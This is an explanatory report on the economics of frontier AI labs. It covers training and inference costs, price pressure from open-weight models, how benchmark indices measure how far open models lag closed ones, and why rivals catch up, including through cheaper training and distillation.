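# Frontier AI Labs' Capability Leads and the Economics of Commoditised Models

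## What does it mean to say that AI models are becoming a commodity?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, code and other output in response to a request. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a developer sets by training the model on very large amounts of text. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and the handful of companies that develop them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. Since 2023, engineers, investors and policy analysts have argued over whether these models are becoming a commodity, a product like wheat or crude oil that buyers choose on price because one seller's is as good as another's. The answer matters financially because the labs spend billions on development, and sellers of a commodity usually have trouble recovering that kind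 of spending.

### How a model is made and sold

The first of two costs is development, which a developer pays for once per model. It consists of pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text drawn largely from the public internet, and post-training, in which the developer refines it with examples, feedback and practice problems. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) collects estimates of the cost of single OpenAI training runs: about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, $4 to 5 million for GPT-3 in 2020, $60 to 100 million for GPT-4 in 2023 and roughly $500 million for GPT-4.5 in 2025.

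The other part is inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests, and its cost recurs with every use. Providers meter it in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. The data firm PitchBook (2026) notes that Anthropic charges five times as much for a token its Opus model writes as for one it reads, and that OpenAI charges six times as much on two of its models. Writing costs more because the chips can read a whole prompt in one parallel pass but write only one token at a time, and they fetch the entire model from memory again for each token. Providers reduce this cost by batching, so that one fetch serves many customers' requests at once. A busy provider therefore has lower costs per token than a half-idle one running the same model on the same chips.

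Customers pay by the token or by subscription. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2025) listed prices for its R1 model of $0.55 per million tokens read and $2.19 per million written. At those prices, a request with a 10,000-token document and a 1,000-token answer cost about three quarters of a cent. Token prices alone can mislead, because the cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used, and some models use many more tokens than others to do the same job.

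Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale, filed in October 2026, shows how the cost of serving customers compares with spending on research and development. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of the year, about 80% of it usage fees from businesses. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion, and research and development cost $9.7 billion. Kahn describes the $9.7 billion as computing, but that cannot be right, because EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a smaller sum for all the company's computing. The rest of the research and development spending is presumably salaries and similar costs. The gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, was about 85%. It leaves out research and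 development, so a lab can have a high gross margin and still lose money.

### What downloadable weights change

Customers can use a closed model only through services that its developer controls or licenses. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, within the terms of its licence. Open weights alone do not make a model open source in the strict sense. None of the sixteen notable open releases examined for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) included the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Buyers therefore get a working model without the means to reproduce it, but a working model is enough for price competition.

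Once a model's weights are public, any hosting firm with suitable chips can sell the same model without having to recover the cost of training it. If one host charges much more than it costs to run the model, another can undercut it, so competition pushes the price towards marginal cost, the cost of serving one more request. That cost is close to zero for ordinary software, but for a model it is mostly computing, so the essay *Unit economics vs. the singularity* puts the price floor at the cost of inference. It is hard for outsiders to tell exactly where that floor is because, as PitchBook warns, a low price may reflect either efficient operation or a subsidy.

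Open-weight models put pressure on the prices of closed models too. They "don't need to win market share to set the price", writes Patience (2026) in *Patience on AI*. A customer who could manage with a free model will pay a closed developer only for what the better model adds. The additional price a buyer pays for the best model over the next-best adequate one is the frontier premium.

A hypothetical example shows why this threatens the recovery of development costs. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model that costs $2 per million tokens to serve, and charges $10. It earns $8 on each million tokens and breaks even after selling 125 trillion. If an equally good open-weight model then forces the price down to $2.50, the developer earns only 50 cents per million and would need to sell sixteen times as many tokens to break even. At $2, it could not recover the $1 billion at any volume.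 If the developer sells 25 trillion tokens a month at the original price, it needs five months to break even. A rival that arrives after four months would leave it with $200 million still to recover at the lower price.

### Three claims in one word

*Taking AI Commoditization Seriously* (Kannegieter, 2025) defines commoditisation as the process by which products become "standardized, marketable objects", with all units interchangeable and sold at the same price. This definition concerns how buyers behave, but Kannegieter traces the underlying problem to what the models can do, since no firm can sustain an advantage in performance. Other writers move from there to claims about profit. The statement that models are commodities may therefore mean that rival models have similar capability, that buyers treat them as interchangeable, or that their sellers earn no more than a normal return, just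 enough to keep capital in the business.

Medicines show that equally capable products may not be interchangeable to buyers, and that even interchangeable products can sell for well above cost. A pharmacy's own-label ibuprofen contains the same dose of the same active ingredient as the branded tablet, yet many shoppers pay several times as much for the brand. For some prescription drugs, the pharmacist substitutes the generic version automatically, so the brand doesn't affect the sale. But if only one or two firms make the generic, they can still charge well above cost, and the price falls only as more firms enter. Even in a crowded market, the firm with the lowest production costs keeps the difference between its costs and its rivals' as profit. A firm that hosts AI models can gain the same advantage by keeping its chips busier than its rivals do.

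Mozilla put the best open-weight AI model of September 2026 three points behind the closed leader on a composite index of benchmarks, at 60% of the price. Yet in its survey of developers, open models reached production use 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, attributes this gap to the tooling around the models, not their ability. The obstacles developers named most often were computing costs, security and maintenance. By the end of October, an open-weight model was the best buy at 3% of budgets, down from 41% in June, according to Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026). Village estimates cost per task, whereas Mozilla used list prices, so their results are not strictly comparable.

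A company that builds capacity well before it has the customers to use it will lose money for a while, even if its product is distinctive, so losses do not prove that a product is a commodity. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Anthropic's S-1* that Anthropic spent about $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, but only 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026.

### The Google memo and DeepSeek's R1

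Much of the vocabulary of this argument comes from a leaked internal Google memo. The memo borrowed the word "moat" from the investor Warren Buffett, who uses it for whatever protects a company's profits from competitors. Patel and Ahmad (2023) of the newsletter SemiAnalysis reproduced the memo on 4 May 2023 in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, adding that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) named the employee as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, who had circulated the memo inside Google in early April.

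Sernau wrote a month after someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model. Hobbyists and university groups immediately began adapting it with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small correction and adds it to the original weights. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has nearly 17 million entries, but a correction built from two tables, each 4,096 by 8, has about 65,000. Such an update cost around $100, and other people could add their own on top. Sernau concluded that outsiders would soon close the remaining gap in quality, and that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a comparable one was free. Sernau also concluded that Google should publish the weights of some smaller models and profit from other people's improvements, as it had with Android.

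He was more confident than his evidence justified. One of his examples was Koala, a model that cost $100 to train and that users rated as good as or better than ChatGPT more than half the time, a figure that counts every tie in Koala's favour. He himself called the evaluation of another model, Vicuna, "suspect". The cheap models also depended on expensive ones. Meta had paid to train LLaMA, on which they were built, and Vicuna's makers had trained it on conversations that users had held with ChatGPT. Training one model on the outputs of another to reproduce some of its abilities is called distillation. The memo was right that copying had become cheap, but its forecast that customers would not pay was wrong: Anthropic alone took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

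A larger shock came on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. The company reported that R1 performed on a par with OpenAI's o1 in mathematics, code and reasoning. It published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, and invited others to distil the model. OpenAI had previewed o1 in September 2024 and released the full version that December. If DeepSeek's own benchmarks are accurate, OpenAI's lead time, meaning the time between one developer reaching a level of capability and a rival reaching it, was about four months from the preview or six weeks from the full release. Verdict compared R1's price of $0.14 per million tokens with OpenAI's $7.50, which was more than fifty times as high. The $0.14 applied only to input that DeepSeek's servers had already stored from an earlier request; fresh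 input cost about four times as much.

The chip maker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value on 27 January, according to *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026). Investors feared that if good models needed little hardware, demand for Nvidia's chips would shrink. Meta's shares also dropped when the market opened, but they had more than recovered by the time *DeepSeek Releases an OpenAI-Comparable Large Language Model* was published that day. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, welcomed the news. He invoked the Jevons paradox, the observation that people often use more of a resource in total once they can use it more efficiently, and predicted that AI would become "a commodity we just can't get enough of". Kannegieter observes that this is good news for a company that rents out computing, as Microsoft does, but much less obviously good for one that depends on selling its own models.

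Much of the alarm rested on a reported training cost of about $6 million. Kannegieter explains that this figure covered only the use of chips in the pre-training run, and that analysts put DeepSeek's spending on hardware at many hundreds of millions. Grogan nonetheless compares the $6 million with the $5 to 10 billion per run that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had projected for 2025 and 2026, and concludes that the projection was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The comparison doesn't work because Amodei was talking about the cost of advancing the frontier with larger models, while DeepSeek had matched a level that OpenAI had already reached.

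### A lead in time or a durable advantage

A durable advantage is one that persists after rivals have had time and reason to imitate it. A developer that always stays four months ahead has no durable advantage in any particular ability, because rivals match each one within four months. Yet it always has the best model on the market. The two main camps disagree about whether that makes a good business.

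On one view, leads vanish and prices fall to cost. Grogan makes the strongest version of this case in a partisan paper, arguing that a lab's spending on pre-training buys nothing exclusive, because the training data is mostly public and the methods behind DeepSeek's efficiency are published. *Unit economics vs. the singularity* is more careful, and more persuasive for it. It accepts that the labs' margins are high now. Ordinary business software earns operating margins of 20 to 30% because of switching costs (what a customer spends or loses in moving to another product), but a programmer can often change models by altering one setting. The labs must therefore keep offering the best model, and distillation lets others come close for a fraction of the cost. If progress slows, the labs will be left competing on price, with margins closer to Walmart's 3% than Microsoft's 43%.

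The opposing camp concedes most of this about any single model. Nicolas agrees that the price of a given level of capability falls at least tenfold a year, but thinks the critics are valuing the wrong thing, because a lab sells a succession of models and its business depends on whether it "stays ahead". If each new model earns a premium while it leads, it can help pay for the next. Anthropic's accounts give this view some support. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates an operating margin of 10% for the first half of 2026 after adjustments, which exclude the cost of paying staff in shares. Without these adjustments, the company made an operating loss of $693 million over the half, though Parekh reports an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter alone.

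A lead in time might also turn into a longer-lasting advantage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's core plan as using its models to build their successors, which would let whoever has the best model improve fastest. *Unit economics vs. the singularity* allows in a footnote that a lab that kept its best model for internal use might stay at the frontier, and that the market might come to look winner-take-all.

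The third quarter of 2026 offered a small test of whether models are becoming a commodity. Anthropic went through what Mowshowitz calls a rough patch in relative model quality, while OpenAI's new model impressed users. Mills (2026) reports in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* that the industry was also turning towards competition on cost. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from about 147% to 45%. Its revenue per dollar of computing fell from $2.08 to $1.72, according to Sacra, though Anthropic attributed the fall in its margin mainly to expensive short-term computing capacity. The lapse in quality may have slowed the company's growth within months, much as the first camp would predict. But revenue still rose by almost half, which is hard to explain if buyers see no difference between models.

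## How far ahead are the leading labs, and how is the gap measured?

Analysts measure a lead either as a capability gap, the difference in points between two models' scores on the same date, or as lead time, in months. To estimate lead time, they usually count back from the release of a rival's model to the earliest date a leading lab offered a model that scored at least as well.

Most published estimates of the gap compare open-weight models, the best of which are mainly Chinese, with closed models, which are mainly American. The estimates range from about two months to about eight, and estimates for a single model vary nearly as much.

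### Points and months

The size of a capability gap depends on how many months behind a rival is and how fast the frontier is moving. Suppose the best closed models gain one point a month on some scale and a rival is four months behind. The capability gap is then about four points. If the closed labs speed up to two and a half points a month while the rival cuts its delay to three months, the gap grows to seven and a half points, even though the rival is fewer months behind.

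GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (Z.ai outside China) released in June 2026, looked closer to the leading models in months than in benchmark points. It scored 51 on the composite index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached only 3.4 months earlier, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60, nine points higher. Months are the better unit for a developer who wants to know how long a new ability will stay exclusive, and points for a buyer comparing what is on sale today.

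Lags in days and gaps in points also behave differently between releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a second Artificial Analysis scale, designed for comparisons over time. When Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the trailing developer releases something better, so an estimate made on release day will be shorter than one averaged over the whole period. The gap in points stays flat and then jumps when a closed lab releases a new leader, as Anthropic did on 9 November with Claude Fable 5.2. On 3 December the scores were 368 for Fable 5.2 and 337 for Kimi.

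### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks. It stops being useful once all the good models get nearly everything right, so no single benchmark can track the frontier for years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. It includes 41 benchmarks, according to the *Overview* by the research group Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the statistical approach.

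That approach adapts item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different papers. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which is how sharply scores on it rise with capability. The expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, and different slopes. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model at 140 should score 25% and a model at 150 should score 72%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, the same two models should score 39% and 59%. ARC-AGI separates models near its own level well and is of little help far from it.

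Benchmarks can be placed on the same scale when some models have been tested on more than one of them. Suppose a model rated 150 from its scores on older benchmarks scores 27% on a new one with a slope of 0.1. The formula then gives the new benchmark a difficulty of about 160. A later model that scores 50% on it is also rated about 160, even if nobody ran that model on the older benchmarks. In practice, Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from every score it has, and requires at least four informative scores for each model.

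The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scales all other scores relative to those two. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index began. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, defines the time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in 50% of attempts. If the conversion still holds, an eight-point gap means that the leader can handle tasks about three times as long.

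### A worked example

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 in the table Epoch AI published that May. This was 6.1 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, the best closed model on sale that day, which scored 157.7. On 23 April OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2 and widened the gap to 6.6 points. The gap with the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro was 7.8 points.

The lead time is measured from the date a closed model first reached Kimi K2.6's score of 151.6. That happened no later than 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least 153 days, or about five months, behind. The release of GPT-5.5 did not change this figure.

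The five-month estimate is sensitive to small changes in score because the frontier moves in steps. GPT-5 had reached 150.0 on 7 August 2025. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 1.6 points lower, it would have matched GPT-5, and the lag would have been more than eight months. That difference is well within Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi of 148.4 to 159.3, which runs from below GPT-5 to about level with GPT-5.5 Pro.

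Kimi's range also overlaps with that of GPT-5.5, which was 155.4 to 165.8, but most of the plausible values still put GPT-5.5 ahead. Epoch has since changed its statistical method so that it can directly state the probability that one model is more capable than another. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimate a 72% probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

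### Estimates of the open-closed gap

In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open-weight models at three months, or about seven ECI points. Its update for the first months of 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), reported a slightly larger gap of four months, or eight points.

The change in points means little, because Epoch refits the whole scale whenever it adds data. OpenAI's o3 model was about six points below GPT-5 in the October edition, but the two were less than three points apart in the May edition. Seven points on the old scale may equal considerably fewer on the new one.

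The four-month average is also hard to reconcile with Epoch's own table. Counting back from Kimi K2.5 in January, GLM-5.1 in early April and Kimi K2.6 later that month gives lags of at least 5.7, 8.0 and 5.0 months. GLM-5.1's lag reaches eight months only because it scored 0.06 points below GPT-5. Epoch may treat an open-weight model as having caught up once its score is within the margin of error, which would shorten the average. Either way, four months looks like the low end of what the ECI supports for that period.

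Estimates of the lag based on the Artificial Analysis scales are shorter still. According to yaroslavvb, the lag peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024, with DeepSeek V3, and had fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. Raschka estimates that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind. He also found that the leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it was released in December 2026. The claim that open-weight models are two months behind therefore applies only to the best Chinese lab when its lag is shortest.

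*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) shows that a forecast can depend heavily on the choice of index. Dborin fitted a straight line to open models' shrinking lag on the main Artificial Analysis index and found that it would reach zero on the date in his tongue-in-cheek title. He then repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed just under five months for the whole period. On 3 December 2026, Raschka's figure for the leading open-weight model's lag was 93 days.

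The newsletter SemiAnalysis ran most of its tests itself. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divided the history of language models into three eras, chose benchmarks to suit each, and measured how long open-weight models took to match an early closed leader.

- In the early era the closed model was GPT-3.5 Turbo. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B overtook it in July 2024, well over a year after its release.
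- In the reasoning era it was OpenAI's o1-preview. DeepSeek needed 8.5 months, because R1 fell 12.1 points short in these tests and only its May 2025 update closed the gap. DeepSeek's own benchmarks had implied about four months.
- In the current era, in which models carry out long jobs with software tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era, and call the trend remarkably consistent. But three observations are weak evidence of a trend, and the size of the drop depends on the starting model. Going from 8.5 months to 4.8 is nearly a halving, but going from 8.5 to six is a cut of less than a third. Catch-up time is probably falling, but it would be unwise to extrapolate to a fourth era.

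Government testers have generally found longer lags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in April 2026, using its own servers. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about as capable as GPT-5, which put it about eight months behind. It scored 800 on CAISI's scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means that GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag. GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2 came out.

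Several estimates cover only cyber capabilities, meaning the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested these since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied the ECI method to cyber tests alone and found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

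Anthropic's researchers suggested a somewhat shorter interval for the same model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in September that GLM-5.3 could build complete working attacks without human help, which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had been the first to do five months earlier. They were comparing when the models gained a kind of ability, and a later model can have that ability while still scoring well below the first.

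Outside cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September 2026 test in which models reasoned about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months. Closed models had improved quickly on this task, with the best scores rising from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a seven-month lag could mean a very large difference in score.

### Why the same model can be two months behind and eight

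Studies often measure different models at different times, which makes it hard to see how much the choice of method affects the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are useful for comparing methods because several groups tested each of them.

| Model and tester | Tests | Level with | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro: DeepSeek's own figures | Public benchmarks it selected | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
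| DeepSeek V4 Pro: yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro: AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro: CAISI | Nine benchmarks, two non-public | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2: yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2: AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2: Cloutier and colleagues | Tool-using tasks | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
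| GLM-5.2: CAISI | Nine benchmarks, one non-public | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2: AISI | Long simulated attacks | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

Part of the difference comes from tuning to public tests. If a developer trains a model on tasks that resemble a well-known benchmark, or leaves the benchmark's questions in the training data, the model's score can rise more than its ability. CAISI's results on two software engineering tests fit this explanation. On SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, they scored 42% and 78%. Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

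The two tests also involve different tasks, so tuning may not explain the whole contrast. SWE-Bench Verified consists of repairs to existing programs, while PortBench requires a model to rewrite a whole tool in another programming language. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, thinks the Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American ones because they want to appear close behind the leaders. But he considers it naive to attribute their standing to that, and calls their models strong.

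Easy tests also understate the gap, because both models score near the maximum. On CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 scored between 96% and 97%, and GPT-5.5 between 96% and 100%. On harder tests DeepSeek V4 was well behind, scoring 46% to GPT-5.5's 79% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and 32% to 71% on a collection of hacking challenges. The overall result also depends on how the subjects are weighted. CAISI gave five subjects equal weight, but it tested this model on only one benchmark each for abstract reasoning and cyber, so two tests on which DeepSeek V4 did badly carried about two fifths of the weight. CAISI committed to the suite before seeing the results, so it did not pick the tests to make the model look weak, but another reasonable suite could have put the gap at six months or ten.

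The gap tends to be wider on long tasks. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, but fell behind in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has few such simulations and can't tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or lack of persistence. Lambert finds in everyday use that open-weight models are less robust with long inputs and that he has to restart them more often. Even Mozilla cites a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%.

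Measured by average task length, though, open-weight models lag closed ones by only about 4.4 months, according to Mozilla's calculation from METR's data. Closed models' time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, so that lag means closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. In the same calculation, open-weight models' time horizons were doubling every 3.9 months, which would mean they are catching up.

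Reactions to Kimi K3 in July 2026 show the risk of generalising from one kind of test. On the Arena website, users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi had finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until that June, in Arena's general text ranking. Six days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated network attack, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a test of 41 software flaws, it never achieved full control of the target, which the best models managed in about 20 cases. Both results can be correct, because Arena voters judge how good an answer looks after a minute's reading, and a model can do well on that measure but still fail at tasks that take a day.

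Even within ordinary office and coding work, Kimi K3's ranking varied. According to Mozilla, which relied mostly on vendors' own tests, it came first in building web pages and was half a point behind OpenAI's Sol on tasks in a computer terminal. On professional knowledge work it trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means Fable 5 would win about 63% of direct comparisons.

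Some errors instead make open-weight models look worse than they are. AISI did not search for the settings that would get the best performance from them, and says it probably underestimated them slightly as a result. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Zhipu for its mathematics tests and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it, so omitting the prompt would have made the gap look larger.

Finally, every look-back estimate counts from a model's release, but labs have their models before then. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate that if Anthropic's Mythos was complete by mid-February 2026, 114 days passed before the company released Fable 5. Rivals also have unreleased models, so one can't simply add these delays to the published lag, but the delay may well be longer at the closed labs.

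Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview only to selected security teams, so a comparison of models on general sale leaves it out. In CAISI's July results on building software exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 about 40%, and Mythos Preview 57%. GLM-5.2 therefore trailed Mythos Preview by about twice as much as it trailed the best models that any customer could buy. Comparing models on sale is right for questions of price and competition, but it understates the leading labs' lead in capability.

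The evidence for mid to late 2026 indicates that the best open-weight models are two to four months behind the leading labs on familiar public tests, and about five to eight months behind on unfamiliar or long tasks. The second range is the better guide to difficult work, because no benchmark includes a customer's own problems.

### How close the closed labs are to each other

The closed labs are closer to each other than to their open-weight rivals. Epoch AI's May 2026 table can be used to count how often first place on the ECI changed hands.

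| Date | New leader | Score | Margin over previous leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 3.5 over GPT-5 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.2 | 0.7 |
| 19 February 2026 | Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 0.7 over GPT-5.3 Codex |
| 5 March 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 | 1.1 |

The lead changed four times in 107 days, and Google's second period in front lasted two weeks. Excluding the more expensive Pro versions, the lead still changed four times, but Google kept its second lead until GPT-5.5 arrived on 23 April. Frequent releases partly explain the turnover. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have between them released a model every 51 days on average in the current era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era and every 213 days before that.

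Three of the four margins are about a point or less, while the uncertainty range for each model is roughly ten points wide, so a slightly different set of benchmarks could have produced a different list of leaders. It is safer to read the table as showing two labs roughly level than as a record of real reversals. At the end of April, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta lay between 159.4 and 155.1, a spread of 4.2 points. Kimi K2.6, the best Chinese open-weight model in the comparison, was another 3.5 points below Meta, a smaller gap on this index than the one between the first and fourth closed labs.

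The lead was wider in November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra's previous record of 169. Bogaart and colleagues note that the score was above the trend for reasoning models, but caution that it is one data point. The five-point margin is larger than any in the table, though Gemini 3 Pro's 3.5-point lead the year before lasted only 23 days.

The model that scores highest on an index is not always the one users prefer. Anthropic never led the ECI in that table, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9 in November 2025, well below Gemini 3 Pro. Yet according to Cloutier and colleagues, most experts date the current era of tool-using models from Opus 4.5, because it was reliable at long jobs and Anthropic had built a good coding tool around it. GPT-5.2 beat it on their benchmarks but did not give users a better experience. Kimi K3 likewise outscored Claude Fable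 5 on their own composite, but they still use Fable for their daily work.

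## Why do rivals catch up, and what could make a lead last?

Rivals catch up partly because training gets cheaper for everyone and partly because they can copy the leader. They read published methods, hire people who worked on the leading model, train on its outputs (distillation), and concentrate on approaches the leader has already shown to work. Researchers have measured the fall in training costs fairly well. Experiments show that distillation works, though nobody has measured how much of the catching up it explains. The evidence on hiring, and on the value of knowing that a result is possible, is mostly anecdotal.

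### Publications, people and proof that something works

Cloutier and colleagues describe catching up as a cycle. One lab finishes promising research and releases a much better model, and then its rivals work out which advances mattered and reproduce them. With reasoning models, rivals had clues well before the first product was released. OpenAI had published a paper on rewarding a model for each correct step of its reasoning, and had hired Noam Brown, a researcher known for game-playing programs that plan ahead. By mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on giving models more computing time per answer. DeepSeek therefore had much to build on when OpenAI previewed o1 that September, so its release of R1 four months later is less surprising.

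Technical knowledge also spreads by word of mouth. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, writes that people in Silicon Valley accept that researchers go home and chat with friends about their models' latest technical secrets. He adds that Chinese labs share more deliberately and build openly on one another's work. Lambert develops open models, so he is well placed to know, but he doesn't estimate how many months a rival saves this way. An employee who changes jobs probably takes more knowledge than a friend would pass on, including what failed, which labs rarely publish. California, where most of the big American labs are based, does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

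Suppose ten research directions look promising, each costs $50 million to try, and only one works. The first lab, trying them one at a time, will spend $275 million on average to find the right one. A rival that learns which one it was spends $50 million. A rival that learns only that one of the ten works still has to search, but it won't give up after six failures. It is hard to tell how much this mattered for any real model, because a release usually comes with papers, rumours and outputs that rivals can study.

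### Cheaper training

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, estimate that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing each year as chips improve. Better algorithms also cut the number of operations needed for the same performance by a factor of 2.8 each year. Together, these gains mean a fixed budget buys about 3.9 times as much effective computing (operations adjusted for algorithmic efficiency) each year. At that rate, a rival could repeat a $100 million training run two years later for about $6.5 million.

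Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to test the effect of algorithms. Their regression separated the effects of computing, release date and developer on scores in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. A score that took a given amount of computing in late 2024 would have taken 7.5 times as much in early 2023. Among major developers, the computing used in the smallest training run that reached a low fixed score, 15% after adjustment for guessing, fell fifty-fold. This is strong evidence that the computing needed to match an old level of capability falls quickly.

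But cheaper training does not fully explain lags as short as those in the previous section. Suppose a rival always has a tenth of the leader's budget and both budgets grow 3.57-fold a year, which is how fast Gundlach and colleagues estimate leading developers have raised their spending. Better chips and algorithms bring the growth in each developer's effective computing to fourteenfold a year. The rival then reaches the leader's present level in about ten and a half months. To stay only five months behind through growth in effective computing alone, it would need a third of the leader's budget. Lambert says the top three American labs have vastly more resources than the developers chasing them, and that he and many other experts had expected a wider gap. If he is right about the resources, something besides cheaper training is shortening the lag.

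### Distillation

In distillation, a developer asks a strong "teacher" model many questions and trains a "student" model to give similar answers. A developer with access to the teacher's internal workings can also use the probability the teacher gave to every possible next word. Customers of a closed model usually see only the text, but this is still very useful. A weak model that solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts, and learns by trial and error, must generate about 1,000 solutions to find one worth learning from. A teacher that succeeds half the time supplies a good solution in about two attempts, with the intermediate steps written out.

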